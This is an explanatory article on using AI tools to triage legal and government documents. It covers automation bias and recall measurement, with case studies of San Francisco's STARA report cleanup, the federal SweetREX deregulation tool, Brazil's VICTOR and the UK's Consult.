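# AI-assisted document triage in legal and government decisions, and automation bias

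## What document triage is and how it can mislead

Document triage means using a tool to find, sort, flag, filter or summarise documents before a person decides about them. Courts, ministries and city governments use it on statutes, case files, applications and letters from the public. The tools range from plain keyword search to large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that are trained on text and can classify and summarise documents, extract information and answer questions. Whichever tool is used, a reviewer signs the result. The reviewer is the official, lawyer or judge who sees the tool's output and is responsible for the decision.

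How much the reviewer sees depends on what the tool does. A search returns the documents that match a query and leaves out the rest. Sorting ranks every document, but reviewers may not read them all. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article by an executive at a firm that handles electronic evidence, describes the version that US litigators probably use most. A model scores every document for likely relevance, people read from the top of the list, and the model learns from their decisions as they go. They stop when relevant documents become rare, so nobody opens the lowest-ranked documents. A flag marks a document or passage as meeting a stated criterion and needing attention. A recommendation proposes the decision itself (grant, refuse, repeal). A summary replaces a long text with a short one, so reviewers can miss something in a document they believe they have dealt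 with.

Offices adopt these tools largely because they have more documents than their staff can read. ACEDS mentions one litigation collection of more than 300 million documents, which would take one person 2,500 years to read at one document a minute for 2,000 hours a year. That collection is extreme, but even 100,000 documents would take the same reader most of a working year. Routine court work also accumulates, including the default judgments studied in a controlled trial in Los Angeles.

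The other argument for triage is accuracy. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, report that two triage methods in their 2011 experiment did at least as well as people reading everything, with a tiny fraction of the effort. They own the trademark on a leading method of this kind, so their report should be read with some care. But they also say that most of the methods entered in the US government's trials of legal search between 2006 and 2011 gave inferior results, so an office learns little about its own tool from the success of another.

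### A worked example

Suppose a city wants to know which parts of its municipal code conflict with a new national law. The code has 1,000 provisions, and 50 of them conflict. A tool processes all 1,000 and flags 75, of which 45 conflict and 30 do not. The other 5 conflicting provisions are among the 925 it did not flag.

| | Conflicts with the new law | Does not conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
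| Flagged | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 920 | 925 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Suppose a tool or reviewer flags 75 of 1,000 documents, and the 75 include 45 of the 50 relevant ones. Precision, the share of flagged documents that are relevant, is 45 of 75, or 60%. Recall, the share of relevant documents that are flagged, is 45 of 50, or 90%. The elusion rate, the share of unflagged documents that are relevant, is 5 of 925, or about 0.5%.

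The elusion rate is the easiest of these to misread, because almost any tool will have a low one when relevant documents are rare. Here, a tool that flagged nothing would have an elusion rate of only 5% (50 of 1,000), but a recall of zero.

Recall can describe the tool alone or the whole process. If the reviewer reads the 75 flagged provisions and wrongly clears 5 of the 45 that conflict, the city finds 40 of the 50 conflicting provisions, a recall of 80%. Grossman and Cormack call this end-to-end recall and calculate it by multiplying the tool's recall by the reviewer's (here 90% times 89%).

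All of this assumes that somebody knows the true number is 50. Evaluators get that number from reference labels, which are the answers they score the tool and the reviewer against. Several trained readers usually have to agree on these labels. To get a complete set, the city would need lawyers to read all 1,000 provisions, which is the work it bought the tool to avoid.

### Visible and invisible errors

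A commission error is acting on wrong advice from a tool. Each of the 30 false flags could lead to one if the reviewer accepts it and the city repeals a sound provision. A flag that the reviewer rejects only wastes reading time. An omission error is missing something because the tool did not point it out. In the example, 5 unlawful provisions stay in force because nobody looked for them.

A reviewer is much more likely to notice the false flags than the missing provisions. Each false flag appears on the screen with the text that refutes it, so a careful reader can catch all 30 and will soon have a fair idea of the tool's precision. The 5 missing provisions don't appear on the screen, so the reviewer can work through the flagged list without a mistake and finish with no sign that anything is wrong and no sense of the tool's recall.

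The classic evidence for this is Blair and Maron's 1985 study, *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, which tested a search system that held roughly 350,000 pages. Lawyers and paralegals searched it for material on a train accident, under 51 requests, and kept refining their searches until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents. Their average recall, the share of relevant documents they found, was about 20%. Their precision, the share of retrieved documents that were relevant, was 79%. Grossman and Cormack conclude that people often mistake high precision for high recall. They also cite a 2009 experiment in which most participants thought they had found 51–60% of the relevant documents when average recall was 7%.

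The false confidence came from judging the whole collection by the documents on the screen, not from the use of keywords. People can make the same mistake with any filter, including today's better tools, which miss less than keyword search does.

### Automation bias and its neighbours

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than its reliability and the other evidence warrant. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that the term only fits where the person had access to information that contradicted the output. In what they call the weak form, the person never consults that information, as when a city lawyer signs a repeal without reading the exemption two lines below the flagged sentence. In the strong form, the person knows about the information and follows the output anyway, as when the lawyer reads the exemption,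 sees that it settles the matter and still signs.

The city bought the tool so that nobody would have to read 925 unflagged texts, although anybody could in principle open the 5 missed provisions. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count errors that stem from an unreasonable workload as automation bias. On their account, which seems right, many omission errors in triage would reflect how the office set up the work rather than the reviewer's psychology. Automation bias applies where the reviewer had a specific cue, for instance where a flagged provision refers to another section and the lawyer does not look it up because it has no flag.

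Reasonable trust can also end in a wrong decision. Romeo and Conti (2025) review 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and describe the goal as calibration, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. In the example, a reviewer who accepted every flag without reading the provision would be wrong two times in five, which is too often for that trust to be well calibrated. A reviewer who skipped the unflagged provisions would miss one conflict in every 185 of them. That may be acceptable for rules on shop signs but not for rules on evictions.

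To measure reliance on a tool, researchers need to know what the reviewer would have decided alone. Reviewers over-rely on the tool when they accept wrong advice in a case they would have decided correctly alone, and rely on it appropriately when they accept correct advice in a case they would otherwise have got wrong. A finished case file normally shows neither, because it contains only the decision made with the tool.

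Anchoring is the pull of whatever information comes first, and it needs no machine. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, trace the concept to the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, who showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant starting value drew people's estimates towards it. A common measure of how far advice moves someone is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) ÷ (advice − first judgment)

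If an official would have awarded €10,000, sees a suggestion of €20,000 and settles on €13,000, the official has moved 30% of the way to the suggestion, giving it a weight of 0.3. Rosbach and colleagues report that this is about the average in earlier research, and that a weight of 0.5 is generally rational if the advice is well meant and independent of one's own first estimate. Moving towards a tool's figure therefore does not prove bias. In the Rosbach experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in view. In their final answers, the experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own earlier one.

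Anchoring and automation bias overlap whenever a tool proposes a number, and some researchers treat anchoring on a machine's advice as part of automation bias. They are still worth distinguishing, because an official can anchor on a colleague's figure as easily as on a computer's, and can be misled by a tool's failure to flag a document even when there is no figure to anchor on.

The opposite mistake to automation bias is algorithm aversion, which means discounting good advice because a machine gave it. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies. In the first, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done. Some first saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts next to the true results. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash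 bonus. The model's forecasts were clearly better in this task, correlating with the outcomes at 0.53, compared with 0.16 for people's. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts and the results were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had just seen it outperform them. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

Which tendency prevails seems to depend on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, found a modest preference for AI when people thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment (d = 0.27, where d is a difference in standard deviations). Otherwise people preferred humans, and more strongly (d = −0.50). MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of patients who want a human doctor to look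 for skin cancer even when the AI is more accurate. By extrapolation, officials might welcome a tool that sorts an archive and resist one that assesses asylum claims. But people who say they prefer human judgment may still not overrule a machine once they have seen its answer.

A triage tool could plausibly lead the same reviewer into both mistakes. The reviewer sees the 30 false flags but not the 5 misses. Visible errors of this sort put off participants in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, so the reviewer might grow sceptical of the flags while still assuming that everything unflagged is fine.

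### The cockpit experiments

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator study by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and others. During a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Of the pilots using it, 75% shut down that engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

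That study left open whether the aid made people less watchful or whether they would have missed things anyway. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people working with and without an aid. The details below come from Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA that gives the same design and figures.

Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator for eight runs of just over eight minutes each. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick and respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a point on the map. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always correct. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another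 6.

| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

In the 1999 article, people with the aid did better over all 100 events than people without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses where the aid was right and about 6 fewer where it failed. The abstract emphasizes that people without the aid outperformed those with it, but this was true only of the events on which the aid failed. On these averages, the aid would have stopped improving overall accuracy once it failed on roughly one event in five, if people had kept trusting it as much. This comparison also counts all errors equally, though errors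 in legal work are rarely equally serious.

Although participants knew the aid was fallible, Skitka found that both kinds of error were more common among those who believed it made them more accurate, and among those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the task (correlations between 0.44 and 0.66). The analysis included only 39 people, who filled in the questionnaire afterwards, so the correlations cannot show what caused what.

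Professional pilots did no better in a related test. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that virtually all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire warning, although they wrote afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that pilots who described their decisions were also likely to "remember" confirming signals that had never appeared. Officials who sincerely say they checked may be just as unreliable.

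These experiments are old, and their percentages are not estimates for a court or ministry today. The students had seconds to react while also steering, and they could check instruments they knew to be infallible. Legal reviewers usually have more time but almost never have an infallible instrument to check. Later experiments have tested people on work much closer to legal review.

Skitka also tested remedies in a follow-up with 144 students. Some worked in pairs, some received training about automation bias, and half of all participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. None of these measures reduced omission errors. The label could hardly have reduced them, because it appeared only with an instruction, and omission errors occur when the aid gives none.

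## Deciding what the tool does and what the official keeps

The remedies that Skitka tested did not change what the aid did. An office can change that, because it decides which part of the work to give the tool. That decision determines which documents the reviewer sees, in what order, and whether advice comes with them.

### Three divisions of work

In the simplest arrangement, the tool makes a list and people judge what is on it. For example, a city asks the tool for every provision that requires a department to write a report, and its lawyers decide which reports to abolish. They can read everything on the list but cannot see what the tool left out. They also lose some context. A lawyer who reads a whole chapter may notice that the report in section 12 is the only check on a power in section 9, but a list of reports shows section 12 without section 9.

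A tool can instead order the queue, so that people handle the most urgent or most promising documents first. This removes nothing from the queue, but a delay can decide a case, and the official who opens one case cannot see what is waiting behind it. A tenant who asks a court to halt an eviction gains nothing if the judge reads the request a week after the eviction. Where staff stop before the end of the queue, as US litigators do, the ranking also determines which documents nobody reads.

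In the third arrangement, the tool recommends a decision and the official confirms or rejects it. The official can see the document, the recommendation and often some reasons for it. But the official doesn't form a view without first seeing the recommendation, and doesn't see any alternatives the tool might have proposed.

Many projects combine these arrangements. A list titled "obsolete provisions", for example, is already a set of recommendations. If the official does nothing, a reporting duty stays in force and a case waits. When a tool makes a recommendation, the office has to choose whether inaction leaves things as they are or puts the recommendation into effect. Two recent US projects that used LLMs to prune legal texts made opposite choices.

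### Finding and evaluating

The question "Does this provision require a report?" can be answered from the text. Trained readers will mostly agree on the answer once someone has settled the borderline cases, such as whether a duty to "inform" the council counts. The office can then use their answers as reference labels to measure the tool's recall and precision.

Whether a report is still useful is a question of evaluation, and nobody can answer it from the text alone. The answer depends partly on facts outside the code. San Francisco required its director of public works to report every two years on zones for newspaper racks, and somebody who read only the code would not learn that the city has removed all of those racks. The answer also depends on what people want from their government. Two politicians who agree on every fact about a city's surveillance cameras can still disagree about whether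 to audit them every year. Nobody can write a reference label for that disagreement, so no test could show that a tool had resolved it correctly.

Finding provisions in a large body of text is worth automating because people do it badly. Stanford HAI's *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (2025), a brief by the researchers who built San Francisco's tool, reports that the US Justice Department tried to count federal crimes in the 1980s and gave up after two years. In the 1970s Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a law professor, had students search the US Code for provisions that discriminated by sex. They used 59 key words, and their list was still incomplete.

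Besides finding documents, a current LLM could probably write a sensible assessment of which reports matter if given a department's budget and each report's download figures, and an official might well want to read it. But writing it would still require weighing staff time against public scrutiny, which is normally a job for people voters can remove. An office that cannot test a tool's evaluations also has little idea when to distrust them.

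Some questions that require judgment look like search tasks. For example, competent lawyers often disagree about whether a statute requires a particular regulation, partly because they disagree about how much freedom agencies should have. But because the question calls for a yes or a no and concerns only legal texts, an office may treat it as a search task. It will then get a confident answer without learning that the answer is disputed.

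### San Francisco's reporting requirements

San Francisco's municipal codes and its Board of Supervisors' resolutions run to nearly 16 million words. To search them, the City Attorney's Office worked with RegLab, a Stanford University research group. RegLab's tool, the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), splits a code into provisions and has an LLM classify each one. In November 2024, voters ordered the city to review its commissions and other public bodies. The office first used STARA to help list these bodies, then to look for every requirement to write a report.

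The tool found 528 such duties, compared with roughly 177 in force in 2000, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025). The office set aside 40 of them because they were in the city's charter, came from a voter-approved measure, or had recently been removed or were already being revised. It then asked the departments which of the other 488 no longer served a purpose.

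| Reporting duties | Number | Share of amendable duties |
|---|---|---|
| On the tool's list | 528 | – |
| Amendable | 488 | 100% |
| Proposed for deletion | 140 | 29% |
| Proposed for modification | 34 | 7% |
| Left alone | 314 | 64% |

The proposed deletions included the newspaper rack report and a quarterly report from the city's redevelopment agency that was more than 80 years old. Most of the modifications would merge reports or make them less frequent. The office left alone reports that tracked spending or bond money, served a continuing policy purpose, or already had an expiry date.

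In this case, the tool listed provisions and people judged them, which suited the task because the tool's mistakes did little harm. If it listed a provision that required no report, a lawyer could cross it off. If it missed one that did, an obsolete report would stay on the books and might waste staff time, but the public would lose nothing. In its announcement, the City Attorney's Office credited the tool with identifying all the reports that the codes required, but gave no estimate of its recall.

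City Attorney David Chiu introduced the resulting ordinance in June 2025. A year later it was 362 pages long, and the people who had to vote on it were struggling to read it. At a committee meeting on 18 June 2026, the board's clerk, Angela Calvillo, who seldom comments on legislation, called it a departure from the norm. *S.F. supervisors balk at 362-page city code rewrite* (Mission Local, 2026) reports that the official digest left out some of the changes, and that Calvillo and a member of her staff could not always tell what the ordinance was changing. Calvillo also said nobody could review and accurately summarise such a text in two days, according to *City hall debate paperwork as a burden or raw material for civic* (San Francisco Public Press).

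On 30 June one supervisor, Myrna Melgar, told the board how she had coped: "I went home and I ran it through Claude." Claude is an LLM made by Anthropic. Melgar supported most of the changes but had identified some she thought deserved scrutiny, and she asked if the city still needed to track whether women earn the same as men. The ordinance's sponsor, board president Rafael Mandelman, postponed the vote by two weeks.

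RegLab's tool had reduced 16 million words to a list, and officials had turned the list into 362 pages. Melgar then used another LLM to get through those pages, which added a second round of triage. This was reasonable, since the clerk herself could not follow the text. But an LLM's summary can leave out a change, as the official digest did. It would be safer to ask the model to list every change with its section number, and then have someone compare that list with the ordinance.

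During the two weeks, amendments restored several reports, according to a later Mission Local article (2026), including the domestic violence data that the police and the district attorney must share, reports on sexual harassment, and updates on how many small businesses the city's case managers serve. The board passed the ordinance by 7 votes to 4 on 14 July and formally adopted it a week later. The ordinance abolished about 140 reports, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

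The opponents accepted that the code needed cleaning up. Supervisor Jackie Fielder objected that the city would audit its surveillance technology every five years instead of every year. Her colleague Shamann Walton wanted smaller pieces of legislation and a public process, and complained that "everyone but the public" had been able to weigh in. Melgar also voted against the legislation, arguing that removing reports involved policy decisions.

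These objections concerned the evaluation, which officials had done themselves, and the decision to put everything into a single vote, not the AI's reading of the code. The office had consulted the departments that write the reports, which bear the cost of writing them and are sometimes the subject of the scrutiny. Residents, journalists and campaigners who use the reports had no comparable part in drawing up the list, an obvious gap that a better tool would not have corrected.

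Another round of sorting by people might have avoided much of the dispute. Newspaper racks could have gone into one ordinance, and surveillance audits and women's pay into another. Calvillo has said that she will send overly complex proposals back to the City Attorney's Office to be split into "bite-sized ordinances". That would take more of the board's time, and the delay would keep pointless reporting requirements in force for longer. Mandelman pointed out that staff who skip such reports are technically breaking the city's law.

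### The federal deregulation tool

The federal project began with a target of eliminating roughly half of about 200,000 federal regulations. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting operation, proposed this in a presentation dated 1 July 2025, which called for running the regulations through an AI tool. The Washington Post obtained the presentation and published the original story that month. Lambert's hostile blog post, *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*, reproduces long passages from it.

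The Post called the system the DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool. Staff at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), where DOGE tried it out, received material that used the name SweetREX, after the DOGE associate Christopher Sweet. The two names seem to refer to the same tool or to versions of it.

The most direct evidence of how the tool worked is HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of instructions and slides that the department released under freedom of information law. The tool compared each section of HUD's regulations with the statutes behind it and entered the results in a spreadsheet with one row per section. Each row gave a yes or no on whether a statute required the section, along with proposals to delete all or part of it. Policy staff could agree, disagree or exclude the section from the exercise. The software then drafted the legal documents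 for the repeal, which lawyers would edit.

The tool had nine criteria for marking a regulation as non-compliant. Four concerned legal authority:

- The regulation has no clear basis in the best reading of the statute.
- It raises serious constitutional concerns.
- It rests on an unlawful delegation of power by Congress.
- It settles a major social, political or economic issue without clear authorisation.

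Three were openly matters of policy:

- It imposes costs on private parties that appear to outweigh the public benefits.
- It harms national interests by impeding things such as innovation.
- It places undue burdens on small businesses or private enterprise.

The remaining two covered regulations that merely repeat the statute and those that classify people by race.

Most of this work is judging rather than finding. Comparing the texts can mostly settle whether a regulation repeats a statute, but deciding whether its costs outweigh its benefits is purely a matter of evaluation. A slide describing the model's input mentions the relevant statutes but no data on costs or benefits. A regulation may also lack authority if it strays from its statute, or be redundant if it stays very close. It could pass by adding useful detail within the statute's limits, but somebody has to judge what counts as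 useful.

The instructions to staff also favored elimination, which they called "the default case". A reviewer who agreed with the tool that a section could go had nothing to write and almost nothing more to do. To keep a section against the tool's advice, the reviewer had to write three or four sentences on why it was essential, and then consider whether parts of it could still go. Deleting a section that the tool had recommended keeping took about one sentence. Keeping 50 sections against the tool's advice would therefore have meant writing 150 to 200 sentences.

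FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* quotes a person familiar with the records who suspects a further bias. This person argued that LLMs tend to adopt the preferences of whoever instructs them, so a prompt that seeks deregulation will produce recommendations to deregulate. That is plausible but untested in the released material. The default and the unequal paperwork would favour deletion even if the model were neutral.

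The tool's defenders had reasonable arguments. The president had ordered agencies to repeal unlawful regulations, and an elected government may decide to repeal rules unless there is a reason to keep them. Legislatures do something similar when they give a law an expiry date. James Burnham, formerly DOGE's chief attorney, called AI "one logical strategy" for making significant progress in limited time. According to the slides, agency staff would make every decision, and their lawyers would be free for more valuable work. The instructions also let reviewers exclude a regulation for procedural reasons, for instance if it had come out of formal negotiations with the affected parties.

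One slide put the promised time saving at 93%, based on average hours per regulatory section. The estimate for drafting a proposal, handling public comments and writing the final rule was ten hours each without the tool and half an hour or less each with it. These figures came from a sales pitch, and there is no sign that anyone timed the work. They also don't account for mistakes that a court or a later administration might have to correct.

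According to the DOGE presentation, the tool had already completed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at HUD in under two weeks, or more than 100 per working day. Three HUD employees confirmed to the Post that an AI tool had recently reviewed hundreds, perhaps more than a thousand, lines of regulations. One who took part said it had made several errors, and that in a couple of places it had marked a regulation as going beyond its statute when in fact "the AI read the language wrong". This is one person's account and gives no error rate, but it shows that a knowledgeable reader could catch such mistakes. At that pace, it is doubtful that every section had such a reader.

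It is unclear what became of the tool. DOGE had planned to finish the government-wide effort by 20 January 2026. In May 2026 FedScoop reported that HUD's public inventory of AI uses did not list SweetREX and that the department had not answered questions about it. Skerry, writing in *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process* for Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes the project, could not establish whether DOGE had used the tool. Neither the released records nor the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, shows whether HUD wrote or rescinded any rule on the tool's advice, so HUD may never have acted on the 1,083 "decisions" in the spreadsheet.

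Other agencies have gone ahead with similar work. The Department of Veterans Affairs released records confirming that it used AI in repealing guidance documents, according to *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* by Democracy Forward, an advocacy group investigating the administration's use of AI. In SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules made with AI.

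SweetREX's listed features included a useful finding tool, which identified the statutory passages most relevant to each regulation. That work is slow for a lawyer, but the results are easy to check. HUD could have given its lawyers those passages without the recommendation, the default or the policy criteria. The lawyers would then have started from the law instead of a proposed deletion. They would still have had to decide what the statutes required, so the savings would have been well below 93%.

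### Sorting court cases and public comments

Courts and consultation teams more often need help with volume than with pruning. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court and the University of Brasília developed VICTOR to sort incoming appeals. The court takes certain constitutional appeals only if the issue matters beyond the parties, and it groups recurring issues into themes. VICTOR suggests which themes an appeal belongs to. If the court has already settled a theme, the appeal can go back to the lower court, which applies the existing ruling.

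In *VICTOR*, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2020) describe a dataset from this project with more than 45,000 appeals and about 4.6 million pages. They compared classifiers that used every page with classifiers that used only the document types court experts considered informative. Using every page worked better, although the experts had expected the opposite. Officials who filter documents by their own sense of what is important may therefore discard material the tool could have used. The court has since introduced other AI tools, including one in 2023 that groups similar cases and one in 2024 that helps with drafting.

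Sorting by theme saves judges from answering the same question thousands of times, but it can also make an appeal with a new argument look like the others in its pile. If staff accept the suggested theme and send the appeal back, no judge on the Supreme Court may see what was different about it. The person who filed it is then the one most likely to notice the mistake, so it matters whether they can object.

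Public consultations have the same difficulty. The UK government's Consult, built by its in-house AI team, uses an LLM to propose themes in consultation responses. Officials review and edit the themes, and the model then assigns each response to them. The Scottish Government ran the first live trial in 2025, using Consult on more than 2,000 responses about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The UK government described the results as nearly identical to those of officials. Later that year it reported that Consult had sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. That is less than two seconds per response, so the experts cannot have read them all closely.

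SweetREX was also supposed to sort comments by argument. According to the HUD slides, it would analyse hundreds of thousands of comments within minutes, and staff would then choose the arguments they believed belonged in the final rule. The slide on time savings listed the existing work for more than 100,000 comments as ten hours per regulatory section. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that DOGE's assumptions about this work were "wildly incorrect", and that reviewing comments often took weeks even for rules the department wanted to issue quickly.

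Grouping responses by theme works well for learning how many people hold a common view, and small errors in assigning responses will rarely change which themes are most common. But if one engineer points out that a proposed standard is physically impossible, the tool may put that response under "concerns about cost" with 4,000 others, where officials could miss it. Officials can partly guard against this by reading a random sample from every group and reading in full every response the tool could not place.

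## Turning a legal question into instructions for the tool

A lawyer who asks a colleague to find every reporting duty in a code can leave a lot unsaid, because the colleague knows roughly what the list is for and will ask about odd cases. A model that sorts thousands of provisions will usually give an answer for each one, including the odd cases, without asking. The office therefore has to decide in advance how to handle those cases and write that down. In San Francisco, the team wrote a definition of a mandated report before it ran STARA, according to Apolitical, a learning network for public servants.

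### Writing the criterion

In *The Abundance of Reports and Incapacity of States*, Ho, Karthik and colleagues (2026) used STARA to search the codes of all fifty US states for reporting duties. They split the question into a three-part test covering the document, its sender and its recipient. The first three instructions below follow that test, and the other two are additions most offices would need.

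1. Does the provision require somebody to submit a substantive written document, as opposed to a routine notice or form? "Reports to" in the sense of "works under" does not count.
2. Is the sender an executive body of the state? Courts, school districts and companies are not.
3. Does the document go to the legislature, to a state executive body or to the public?
4. Does the duty still apply? If it ended on a date that has passed, answer "expired".
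5. Quote the words that support each answer. If the text does not settle a question, answer "unclear" and quote the words that cause the doubt.

A provision goes on the list if it passes the first four tests, and a lawyer reads the unclear ones. A keyword search for "report" would return these three real provisions, which each fail a different test. A Kentucky law states that a director "shall report to the secretary", but this describes a chain of command. Iowa requires school districts to report on their help for struggling readers, but school districts are local bodies. In North Carolina, a sheriff who sells seized property files a report with the clerk of the court, who is part of the judiciary.

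An invented borderline case is "The commissioner shall keep the governor informed, in writing, of progress in reducing waiting times." The sender and the recipient both qualify, but a two-line email might satisfy the duty. Whether that counts as a report depends on what the list is for. An office that wants to cut paperwork can leave it out, while one that wants to know how the governor supervises the commissioner should include it. Under the instructions above, the model should answer "unclear" and quote "informed, in writing". Once the lawyers have decided, they can add a rule (say, that a duty to inform counts only if the law sets a deadline or a schedule) and give this provision as an example of what to leave out.

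Separate questions also make mistakes easier to find. While a bare "no" gives the reviewer nothing to check, the reviewer can check a "no" to question 2 in seconds if the sender's name is beside it.

Old provisions that remain in a legal code can cause trouble. Michigan's code, for example, still contains a benefit formula for claims from before October 2000. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked how states calculate benefits without saying whether expired provisions counted, and then had to score a tool that had counted them. They advise stating the relevant date, how to treat expired provisions and how exceptions affect the answer. Rules that apply only in part also need precise questions. If Utah overpays a claimant through its own mistake, it cannot recover its legal fees, but the claimant still has to return the money. The question "Does the state waive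 recovery?" should specify whether it means the overpayment or the legal fees.

A definition can change even a simple count. San Francisco had published a list of 134 commissions and similar bodies. When the City Attorney's Office wrote down its definition of a commission, only 111 of those bodies met it.

A wider definition misses fewer provisions but gives people more to read. Ho and colleagues checked STARA's results against California's own database of agency reports, which contained 1,831 reports that the tool should have found. It found 92.2% of them and missed 142. The keyword filter had removed 27 of those, and for most of the other 115, the result depended on what counts as a report. A looser definition and a broader filter raised recall to 97.1%, but the tool then returned more than 14,000 possible reports, many of them routine exchanges of information. Officials in California and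 Maryland had found earlier lists too long, so the researchers kept the narrower version. That makes sense for a clean-up, where a missed duty stays in the law. An agency that wanted to know everything it was legally obliged to send might reasonably prefer the longer list.

### How STARA works

In *What Is the Law?*, Surani, Gailmard and colleagues describe how STARA applies such criteria to a whole code. It first splits the code into its smallest numbered units and records each unit's place in the hierarchy of titles, chapters and sections. It then combines or divides these units into pieces of roughly 1,000 words. In the developers' tests, pieces under 100 words often lacked context, and pieces over 2,000 words were too complex for the model to handle reliably. Newer models can handle much longer texts, so the upper limit is probably out of date.

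Splitting a statute also creates a problem, because a single sentence can run across many numbered paragraphs. For example, one paragraph of the US Code begins "Any efficiencies or cost savings achieved" and has no main verb, so it imposes no requirement when read alone.

STARA therefore attaches the text that each piece depends on. For this paragraph, it adds the preceding headings, the opening words of the list (which require the president to send Congress a reorganisation plan) and the definition of "Corporation" from elsewhere in the law. With this context, the model can identify the fragment as a description of part of a report. The software also has to determine where each definition applies, since a term that San Francisco defines for Chapter 41 may mean something else in Chapter 42. If it attaches the wrong definition, the model may misread every provision that uses the term.

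The next step is an optional keyword filter, which discards any provision that contains none of the chosen words. For the fifty-state search, these included "submit", "audit", "publish" and "study". A broad filter saves a lot of computing and usually discards little that is relevant, but no later step can recover what it discards. The search for San Francisco's commissions cost 86 cents in computing, so a city could probably afford to skip the filter.

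Finally, an LLM checks whether each remaining provision meets the criteria, explains its answer and extracts details such as who must report and how often. This step removes the Kentucky director from the list, which a keyword search cannot do. It also introduces reasoning errors. In one test, STARA misread a Michigan law on sharing information with the food stamp programme as permission to deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits.

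In the fifty-state search, the model read one section at a time, so it could not detect when another section had repealed a duty. STARA also doesn't merge duplicates, so somebody has to do that before counting the results. The developers first reported 2,305 federal criminal provisions and later corrected the figure to 1,983 because they had made a mistake removing duplicates.

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Surani and colleagues ran the search for federal crimes four times, adding components each time.

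| Version of the tool | Precision | Recall | Details complete and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, basic instructions | 58% | 99.0% | 28% |
| Plus detailed criteria and examples | 76% | 98.7% | 32% |
| Plus the opening and closing words of split sentences | 96% | 98.4% | 70% |
| Plus headings, definitions and cross-references | 98% | 99.8% | 76% |

Recall was high throughout, so here the better instructions and added context mainly reduced the number of false flags people had to read. With about 1,940 real crimes on the list, a precision of 58% would mean roughly 1,400 false flags, against about 40 at 98%. The evidence for adding definitions and cross-references is weaker than the table suggests, because the researchers checked 50 results per version and the last rise in precision reflects a difference of one provision. Even the full system gave an incomplete or wrong account of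 the offence or its penalty in about a quarter of cases. An official who relies on the extracted details without opening the statute will make mistakes that the precision figure does not measure.

### Testing STARA against lists made by people

Surani and colleagues tested STARA on three subjects for which people had already compiled lists.

| Task | Already listed | Newly found | Precision | Recall of listed items |
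|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections requiring reports to Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
| Federal criminal provisions | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

The new finds are the more impressive result because they show how much the existing lists had left out. The city also had two employees search part of its code for about two hours. One found 21 of the 35 known bodies there (60%), and the other found 30 (86%).

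The recall figures are probably too high, because the researchers could only measure recall on provisions that somebody had already found. The earlier list of crimes came from a search for stock phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned", which any tool should find. Recall could be much lower for crimes described in unusual language. Surani and colleagues acknowledge that STARA and the earlier searchers may have missed the same provisions, since both used keywords.

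The 33 new finds also need checking. The other 111 commissions were known to be real, so if 6% of the 144 were false flags, all of those, about nine, would be among the new finds.

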